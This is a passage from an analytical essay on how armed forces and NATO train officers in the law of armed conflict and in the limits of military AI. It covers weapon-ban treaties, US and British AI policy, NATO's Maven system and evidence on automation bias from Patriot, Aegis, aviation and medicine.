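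That kind of check works best for equipment. If a tanker's fuel hose doesn't fit an ally's aircraft, the problem shows up on the first day. But a unit with a poor understanding of proportionality can get through a whole exercise without anyone noticing, unless the organisers include a problem that exposes it. Even how well allies work together in general is hard to assess. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO*, an article from the US Army War College, examines whether the alliance could adapt an existing tool to measure it.

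### The standard for law-of-war training

NATO's standard for law-of-war training is STANAG 2449, first issued in 2004. The catalogue entry for the 2012 edition, *Training in the Law of Armed Conflict*, says its purpose is to set "a minimum standard of training" so that NATO operations comply with the law. The *Law of Armed Conflict NATO Training Group Task Group Update*, a notice from the group that revised the standard, says members can also use it to assess their own programmes.

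Hegedüs and Samu (2014), the Hungarian officers who worked on the revision, describe a looser arrangement in *Legal Working Group meeting in Budapest*. They call the new version a recommendation that governments can use to develop their own training. The teaching material binds neither the members nor NATO. The two descriptions are compatible if a government that ratifies the standard promises a minimum of training but keeps control over what its instructors teach.

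Members insist on that control because, although they agree that soldiers must learn the law, they disagree about parts of it. Most European allies have joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed treaty rules on precautions, but the United States and Turkey, for example, have not. Hegedüs and Samu therefore stress that the material is not an official interpretation by NATO or any of its members.

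The standard has not made the amount of training equal across countries. When its first edition was in force, Slovakia may have met the minimum, but its soldiers got less than half as much instruction a year as the Canadians they might have to fight alongside.

The working group also designed a template for teaching slides that governments could easily adapt. This would help a small army with few military lawyers, though most of the American officers surveyed in 2001 did not think slides were effective. For a companion standard on rules of engagement, the Joint Warfare Centre prepared slides and, more promisingly, scenarios in which soldiers could practise deciding when to use force.

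Experts from Austria, Finland, Israel and Sweden, all then outside NATO, attended the group's meeting in Budapest in January 2014. The standard couldn't bind their governments, but they could adopt it and learn what their partners' soldiers were taught. This may be the standard's main achievement so far, since nobody seems to have tested whether soldiers trained under it behave differently from others.

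### Fighting beside an ally that hasn't banned the weapon

Treaties can more directly change how allies fight together, because they forbid members to take part in certain acts. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring them, and from helping or encouraging anyone else to do so. The United States never joined, so its allies in the treaty had to work out what counted as help.

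A British engineer who laid a mine for an American unit would clearly break the mine ban treaty, but it is less clear whether a British officer would break it by helping to plan an operation in which Americans might lay mines. When Britain, Canada and Australia ratified the treaty, each declared that merely taking part in a joint operation did not count as prohibited assistance. The declarations left some questions open, such as whether an ally's tanker could refuel an American aircraft carrying mines.

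Governments tried to settle this in advance when they negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill a farmer or a child years later. The United States did not join this treaty either, and several of its allies insisted on article 21, which lets them keep operating with American forces.

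Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members cooperate militarily with countries that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of weapon is entirely under the member's control.

A German observer under fire could therefore ask an American battery for artillery support. Germany would not break the treaty if the Americans decided on their own to fire cluster shells, but it would if the observer had sole control over the choice of shell and asked for cluster munitions.

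The article also requires members to tell their partners about their own obligations, encourage those partners to join, and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapons. This gives even a small ally a reason to raise the subject in a coalition headquarters before fighting begins.

Governments disagree about how much the clause permits. Norway says the clause doesn't authorise members to do anything the treaty forbids, so the ban on assistance still applies during joint operations. Canada's 2014 law is much more permissive. It allows a Canadian commander to direct an operation in which an ally might use cluster munitions. Canadians may even expressly ask the ally to use them, as long as Canada doesn't have exclusive control over the choice. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiators, resigned over the government's plans for the law.

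Canada did this because its officers serve in American headquarters, and it didn't want them to face prosecution for an American decision. But a Canadian officer can now lawfully ask an ally for a weapon that Canada has promised never to use. The need to work together lowered the standard towards that of the United States, which is outside the treaty.

### Did the United States change its practice?

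The United States used few anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions in the years after the treaties banning them. It used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War and stopped producing them in 1997. In the two decades after the mine ban, its only known use of them was one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. American and British forces fired thousands of cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. In the decade after the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, the only known American use was a strike in Yemen in December 2009 that killed about 40 civilians.

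The treaties are probably part of the reason. After Norway and Britain joined the cluster munition treaty, the United States removed its stocks of these weapons from their territory, which made them harder to use in a European war. An American commander who wanted to use such weapons in a coalition also had to expect allies to object.

But other explanations are plausible. The United States banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty. After 2003 it mostly fought insurgents who lived among civilians. Cluster munitions, which hit a wide area, were of little use against them and could do great political damage. Unexploded bomblets had also endangered American troops. We can't tell how much restraint the treaties added until the United States has a strong military reason to use these weapons.

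The war in Ukraine came close to providing such a test. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary ammunition. Neither Ukraine nor Russia had joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, and both were already using them. Journalists reported that some of the American shells had passed through Germany, which had joined. In November 2024 the United States also agreed to supply anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine had promised under the mine ban treaty not to acquire any.

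The United States' policy on its own use of mines had also depended on who was president. Barack Obama's administration gave up mines outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump's reversed that policy in 2020, and Joe Biden's restored it in 2022. Pressure from allies and the example of the treaties may have influenced the Democratic administrations, but they did not produce a policy that survived a change of government.

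### Leaving the landmine treaty

Five NATO members have since left the mine ban. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the five governments argued that it was too dangerous to rule out a weapon that might slow an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

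Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership of the mine ban treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country that withdraws while at war remains bound until the war ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would be most tempted to leave when the rule mattered most, but they had no way to make a country under invasion obey it.

These withdrawals fit Morrow's theory that governments keep the rules when they expect their enemies to keep them too. The Baltic states joined the mine ban between 2003 and 2005, around the time they joined NATO, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. By withdrawing, their governments changed the law that applied to them, openly and with the required notice. Their soldiers still knew the law and followed NATO's training standard.

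NATO members that remain in the mine ban treaty now have to operate with members that have left it. Germany is stationing a brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania, and Canada and Britain lead NATO forces in Latvia and Estonia. If Lithuania mines its border, German soldiers may have to defend positions behind the minefields. They can't lay or transport the mines, but their officers would need to know where the mines are and plan around them. The mine ban has no equivalent of article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so Germany will have to decide for itself when planning around an ally's minefield becomes helping to lay it.

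## What do military AI norms ask of officers, and who teaches them?

No treaty limits military AI the way the mine ban treaty limits landmines. Governments have instead written declarations, alliance principles and rules for their own forces. In most of these texts, governments expect officers to use judgement and take responsibility for what they do with AI, and in several they also expect officers to understand its limits. None of the main texts sets a minimum number of training hours or requires a test. The training that armed forces describe in public mostly covers how to use the new systems. The United States led the declaration with the clearest passage on training, but since January 2026 it has prioritised speed.

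### What the texts expect officers to know

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, says governments should train everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should help them judge each situation on its merits and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

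Suppose a decision-support system marks a truck as a missile launcher. A lieutenant with this training would know what kind of pictures the software had learned from, and perhaps that it often confuses launchers with timber lorries when there is snow on the ground. She would know that a confidence score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean that nine such trucks in ten are launchers. She would look for evidence from other sources before passing the target on. The colonel who approves the strike needs to know this too, since the declaration covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who use it. The rules of distinction and precautions already require both officers to check the target, and the AI norm adds what they need to know to check it properly.

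All ten measures in the declaration begin with "States should", and none is legally binding. Governments that endorse it promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. The United States had 32 endorsements for the declaration on 1 November 2023, according to a 2023 Lieber Institute article with the same name as the declaration, and 47 later that month, according to the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

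NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which an officer can hardly exercise with a system he doesn't understand. But none of them mentions training, so a government could endorse all six without changing what its staff college teaches.

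Britain has turned its principles into an internal instruction, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. One of those principles requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The instruction gives named senior officers responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry. Officials and officers must follow it, so it is more binding than a declaration, though a minister could replace it without asking Parliament.

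The American equivalent for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires the armed forces to establish training and doctrine "applicable to the system in question", so a general course on AI would not be enough. It also requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

People often misunderstand that phrase. The directive allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, as long as senior officials approve the design. Yet a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". A captain who learned the rule from that statement could badly misjudge what such a weapon might do after launch.

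Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside it, although the software may have more influence on who dies than the missile does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring more officers under the training requirement, including intelligence staff who never handle a weapon.

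### Who signed, and who stayed out

Support for the declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has weakened since 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series, which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 the second's, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The A Coruña document covers training and education for people who operate military AI, and encourages governments to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security".

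Neither the United States nor China endorsed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), though at least one of them had supported each of the earlier documents. By July 2026 the Spanish government's list of endorsements had grown to 45, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing, and all four have also left the mine ban treaty. Fear of a Russian attack may make them wary of any new promise about weapons, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Finland also left the treaty and still endorsed the declaration.

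The United Nations has made slow progress towards binding rules. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 to urge governments to finish work on the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against. The work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A 2023 report from these talks listed training and instructions for operators among the measures that would help keep autonomous weapons within the law.

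The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most support. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed only to further talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. It also reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

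| Text | Legal force | Who supports it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | None | More than 50 governments, but not China or Russia | Governments report on themselves |
| NATO's principles (2021) | None, but a political commitment | All NATO members | Members, with advice from a NATO review board |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding inside Britain's Ministry of Defence | Britain | Senior officers and officials in the ministry |
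| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | United States | Senior Pentagon officials |
| A Coruña declaration (2026) | None | 45 governments by July 2026, but not the United States or China | No outside body |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | None | Large majorities, with the United States and Russia against in 2025 | No outside body |
| Talks under the weapons convention | No agreed rules on autonomous weapons yet | Any party can block consensus | Nothing to check yet |

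The strictest checks are internal, and outsiders can see little of them. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a weapon's published weaknesses. The Pentagon could still publish how many reviews it has held, how many designs it has sent back and how many operators have completed the required training.

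### Three kinds of lesson

An "AI course" for officers could teach use, limits or duties. Lessons in use cover how to search the system, build a map and send a target to the next desk. Lessons in limits cover when the system tends to be wrong, how an enemy might fool it and what to check it against. Lessons in duties cover who may approve what, which records to keep and when to refuse. An officer could use the software expertly and still know almost nothing about its limits or his own duties. Attendance figures, where they exist, rarely show which kind of lesson people attended.

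In August 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway trained more than 100 people to use the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by the American company Palantir. The centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) mentions one version of the course for general participants and another for developers. The instructors included a captain from NATO's military headquarters. Palantir's developers and the headquarters' Maven team helped participants write scenarios for an upcoming exercise.

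The centre's account doesn't mention the course's hours, a test or a syllabus. It describes the system's benefits at length, but not its errors, automation bias or the user's legal duties. The instructors may have covered these, because a short news item wouldn't list every lesson. But the people quoted talk about speed and better decisions, so those were presumably the main reasons for the course.

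The supplier's involvement is useful because Palantir's engineers probably know the software's weaknesses better than any officer does, but awkward because their company benefits when customers rely on its product. Armies have long taken outside help with the law of war, but the ICRC doesn't sell anything to the armies it teaches. It would be sensible for engineers to teach the software and for an officer who has seen it fail to teach its limits, since soldiers in Australia and the Philippines wanted instructors with operational experience.

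The United States has planned AI education for longer than most countries. In 2020 the Pentagon published an AI education strategy that divided its people into six groups, from leaders who set policy to ordinary users. In 2025 the Air Force issued a doctrine note on AI, which informs officers but lacks the authority of full doctrine, and the Army announced a new specialty for AI officers. These specialists should be able to warn a commander about a weak system, much as a legal adviser warns about an unlawful attack. To do that, they would need to be in the headquarters when the commander decides, and the Army has only just begun to create them.

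There are far more ordinary users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and offered free training sessions to build their confidence in using AI. That is a reasonable aim for people who have never tried a chatbot, but a lesson on automation bias has almost the opposite aim, because it should make users less confident in some of the answers they get.

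Britain's JSP 936 requires suitable skills and understanding but doesn't prescribe a common course or a number of hours. The country's main doctrinal paper on working with intelligent machines, a 2018 concept note called *Human-Machine Teaming*, explores how forces might use them but doesn't set out what to teach. Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy, which aims for AI-enabled forces by 2030, makes talent and training one of its five lines of effort. The strategy is a plan, so it doesn't show how many officers have learned anything.

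None of these American, British and Canadian policies includes figures for how many officers have taken lessons in AI's limits or how long the lessons lasted. The 2009 comparison lists national training hours for the law of war, but nobody seems to have compiled a similar list for AI. Such a list would have to count lessons in using AI separately from lessons in its limits and officers' duties, because otherwise an army could appear the most responsible just by running thousands of software demonstrations.

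### The American strategy of January 2026

Hegseth heads the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. On 9 January 2026 he signed its new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users want.

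The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its later plan for applying them emphasised governance and workforce development, according to the Department of the Air Force. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the principles or formally repeal them, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, so the status of the principles is uncertain.

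He also redefined "responsible AI". The section on it mainly requires that the department not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that its models be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". The section contains nothing about automation bias, human judgement or teaching users where a model fails.

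Defense One (2026) includes responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove. That goes somewhat further than Hegseth's text, whose passage on blockers covers matters such as data sharing, testing, certification, contracts and hiring. The reference to testing may matter more in practice. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and most of the Pentagon's AI rules, including Directive 3000.09, are departmental policy. The board might never waive the directive's requirements, but the strategy doesn't prevent it from doing so.

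Several of the strategy's targets would also make it harder to teach officers the limits of AI models. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. An instructor who spent March learning where a model fails could find in April that the class was using a different one. Instructors can still teach habits that apply to any model, such as checking an answer against evidence the model hasn't seen. But the Political Declaration calls for training on the capabilities and limitations of the specific system, and instructors would have little time to discover them in a month.

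The strategy measures success partly by how much people use AI. An officer who rightly rejects the system's recommendation and goes back to the drone video has used the system well, but a count of logins or queries won't show that. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review, so a commander who wanted to practise fighting after an enemy had disabled the AI might need to explain why the exercise still counted. Colombia's body counts are an extreme example of why a headquarters should be careful about what it counts and rewards.

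Hegseth's case for speed has some merit. An older model may make more mistakes than its replacement, and some of those mistakes could kill civilians. A company's terms of use are also an odd source of military rules, because the company can change them but voters can't. Without the supplier's restrictions, though, limits on military AI use depend more on the law and the people applying it. The strategy gives officers that extra responsibility without ordering anyone to prepare them for it, and the administration has moved hundreds of military lawyers to other duties.

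A White House order later filled part of this gap. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it also ordered a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, which is close to the wording of the Political Declaration. The administration was cutting back oversight of AI but apparently still saw a practical reason to teach people when the technology fails. The curriculum's usefulness will depend on who has to take it and for how long.

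The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Until it does, instructors have to teach a rule they know is about to change.

Congress could make the rule more stable. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which instructors could use to build lessons on real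 mistakes, as ISAF did with its records of civilian harm.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was hardly trying to slow the department down. The office that would have to test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. If Congress enacts the rules without restoring the money, the Pentagon will have fewer people to check whether its systems meet the clearer standards.

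### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants it to reach initial readiness by 1 October 2027 and to choose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

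The idea has grown quickly. In April Hegseth had told lawmakers to expect a smaller headquarters inside an existing command, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*. That month U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, also set up its own separate autonomous warfare command, as its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports.

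The new command could have a large influence on teaching. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and people that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. The project's leaders also planned to give the services direction by 4 December on new careers in robotics, which would need courses, instructors and standards for promotion. The Senate committee proposed a similar command with responsibility for joint training and doctrine, so one organisation would decide what every operator learns about a drone's limits.

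That could be an improvement on several services each writing their own lessons. But the mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used on them. It mentions neither the law nor human judgement. A mission statement has to be short, and the lawyers may become involved later. But lessons added late may fit the command poorly, as happened with American human rights courses for foreign armies.

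The command's founders will also shape what its members regard as normal, much as West Point seems to shape its cadets. Drone operators will have their own schools, heroes and stories. If the first instructors talk openly about strikes they called off, their students will probably learn that calling off a strike is part of the job.

### What partners inherit with Maven

While Washington was rewriting its policy, NATO adopted a system with American origins. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. The later Maven Smart System combines many kinds of data into one picture that staff can use to plan operations and manage targets. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). In *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, Rozouvan reports that the purchase took only six months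 and involved no competing supplier. A NATO representative told her that Maven was already in use in nine member countries.

NATO Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). It also received clearance to run on NATO's classified network for exercises and real missions. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" in late November, but NATO's own announcement is the better authority. The milestone means that the software met the headquarters' requirements, not that the people using it are ready. In March Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's joint headquarters, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

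The system comes with some useful safeguards for partners. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team, says that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. A country that supplies a picture can tag it "not for targeting", and the software then keeps it out of the targeting process. "You can't even make the mistake anymore," his colleague Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke says in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

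This norm is built into equipment, and it should work better than a lecture on respecting other countries' restrictions, because the tag will still be there when a tired officer forgets the lecture. But it only works if someone has tagged the picture correctly, and it can't detect that an untagged picture shows a school. The safeguard only enforces the restrictions of the country that supplied the data, so an officer still has to protect the people in the picture.

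NATO has also been quicker to standardise data than to standardise what officers understand about AI. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Maven complies with NATO standards 4774 and 4778, which govern how countries write confidentiality labels and attach them to data. People will notice a faulty label, like an ill-fitting fuel hose, much sooner than a staff officer's excessive trust in the system. NATO has a loose training standard for the law of war but does not seem to have published an equivalent for people who use AI to choose targets.

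National staffs that use the same software can make the same mistakes. If two staffs both use Maven, both may mistake a hostel for a barracks and take their agreement as confirmation. With different software, one might identify the hostel, and the disagreement would make someone look again. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that its own version of Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Fewer systems are easier to maintain and teach, and a correction can reach everyone at once, but officers then have to look outside the software for a second opinion.

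Maven's range of uses makes this harder to teach. More than 50 applications ran on NATO's version by the end of 2025, and it supports models from several companies, including Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. Forces News compares it to a smartphone to which users can keep adding apps. Under the Political Declaration and NATO's own principles, military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for them. NATO could meet that standard by testing each application separately, but a general Maven course won't teach an officer the limits of every application.

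Officers who share a system may also have different duties. In a NATO headquarters, a British officer working under JSP 936 and an American officer working under Hegseth's strategy may look at the same screen. Both governments endorsed NATO's principles in 2021, but of the two, only Britain has endorsed the A Coruña declaration and joined Additional Protocol I. Someone other than the software supplier has to teach each officer which rules apply to the recommendation on the screen.

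Maven now has more than 10,000 NATO users, and David wants many more. He told Forces News that admirals and generals support the change but that a "frozen middle" of officers at about his level would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", which he called dangerous. He may well be right about most of them, because ignoring good information can also get people killed. But some may be reluctant because they have seen the system make a mistake or don't know how to check it. Trainers should find out why officers are reluctant before trying to change their minds, since those who ask how the system reached its answer are doing what the Political Declaration calls for.

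The Joint Warfare Centre could do both jobs. Its staff already invent legal problems for NATO headquarters to work through, and they now use Maven in the exercises they run. They could feed Maven a convincing but false report that a clinic is a command post, add two supporting reports that secretly come from the same source, and see whether anyone asks where the information came from before approving the strike.

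## Can training keep people from relying too much on military AI?

Training may make officers less likely to follow bad advice from a machine, but nobody has yet shown that it does. In a 2025 experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system less than half as often as other young people. But the cadets differed from the comparison group in many ways besides their training. In addition, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made worse diagnoses when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. Some soldiers make the opposite mistake and ignore software that is right. How much people rely on AI also depends heavily on what the screen shows and how long they have to check it, which instructors usually don't control.

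### How rare errors get through

The Political Declaration asks governments for training that reduces automation bias. This bias can grow out of sensible experience, though it can look like laziness. Suppose an analyst checks vehicles that a decision-support system has marked as missile launchers. (The numbers here are invented.) The system is right 95% of the time, so 50 of its first 1,000 alerts are wrong. A careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the analyst checks every alert, he will catch 40 errors and miss 10, and he will spend about four hours per error caught.

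Most of those hours will seem wasted. The first 20 alerts he checks have a better than one-in-three chance of all being correct. After a few weeks he starts checking only one alert in ten and accepts the rest. At that rate he would catch about 4 errors in 1,000 alerts and miss 46. The software has not got worse, and he could still state its error rate correctly in a test.

| Invented example, per 1,000 alerts | Wrong alerts | Caught | Missed |
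|---|---|---|---|
| System right 95% of the time, every alert checked | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| System right 95% of the time, one alert in ten checked | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| System right 99% of the time, nothing checked | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Better software may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. If an improved version is right 99% of the time and the analyst stops checking it, he will miss as many errors as he did when he carefully checked the weaker version. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

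The analyst could also overlook a real launcher because the system never marked it. Researchers call this an error of omission, while following wrong advice is an error of commission. Most of the evidence from armed forces concerns errors of commission.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode it picks out the threats, and a person decides whether to fire.

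Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Later in the campaign, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These were two of only eleven Patriot launches in the war. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died.

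The British board of inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. One was a fault in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. Others involved the Patriot system, including the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, the rules for firing and the crew's training, according to FlightGlobal (2004). A better-trained crew might have questioned the classification, but it would still have seen a misleading display and received no answer from the aircraft.

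American reviewers criticised the training more directly. For twelve years the Army had taught Patriot officers to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Other critics said that crews practised "rote drills" instead of exercising judgement.

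The Army's default setting for Patriot encouraged the same habits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system. It quotes Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the normal way to fight. Automatic engagement made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time, but it was much riskier in a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

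But giving the decision back to a person was not enough to prevent mistakes. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification. According to Breaking Defense, the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is in effect fully automated.

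The Army could change the setting within days, but restoring the skills that crews had lost over twelve years would take longer. The crews had already had a lot of training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the machine, so more of the same would probably have made things worse.

### Why the Navy's approach wasn't safe either

Aegis, which defends American warships, has similar technical abilities to Patriot, including a mode in which it can fire without human action. But the Navy involves people more in operating it. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might be faulty.

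In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

Researchers call this opposite mistake algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An instructor who teaches only suspicion could make it more common. Human involvement doesn't guarantee caution. The same Navy manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct signal from it.

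Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to show that organisations can build quite different habits around similar machines. That seems right, but their comparison can't establish which approach is safer. The accidents happened in different wars, and the comparison leaves out how often each system's crews correctly held their fire. The manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it dates from three years after the airliner was shot down.

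### What trained pilots and doctors still got wrong

The idea that instruction alone often fails to remove automation bias comes largely from aviation. Airline pilots are highly trained, closely monitored and familiar with the limits of their equipment, yet a badly designed cockpit can still mislead them. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but they didn't recover, partly because so many other alerts had appeared at once. The crash also raised concern that years of automated flying had weakened pilots' skills, as twelve years of missile drills had weakened Patriot officers' skills.

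Accidents like this can't show how much a course helps, because they have many causes and nobody records the errors that training prevented. Experiments in medicine are more useful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Long experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

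A course on AI didn't fully protect doctors from relying too much on it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. That is about as long as German or Canadian soldiers spend on the law of war in a year. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

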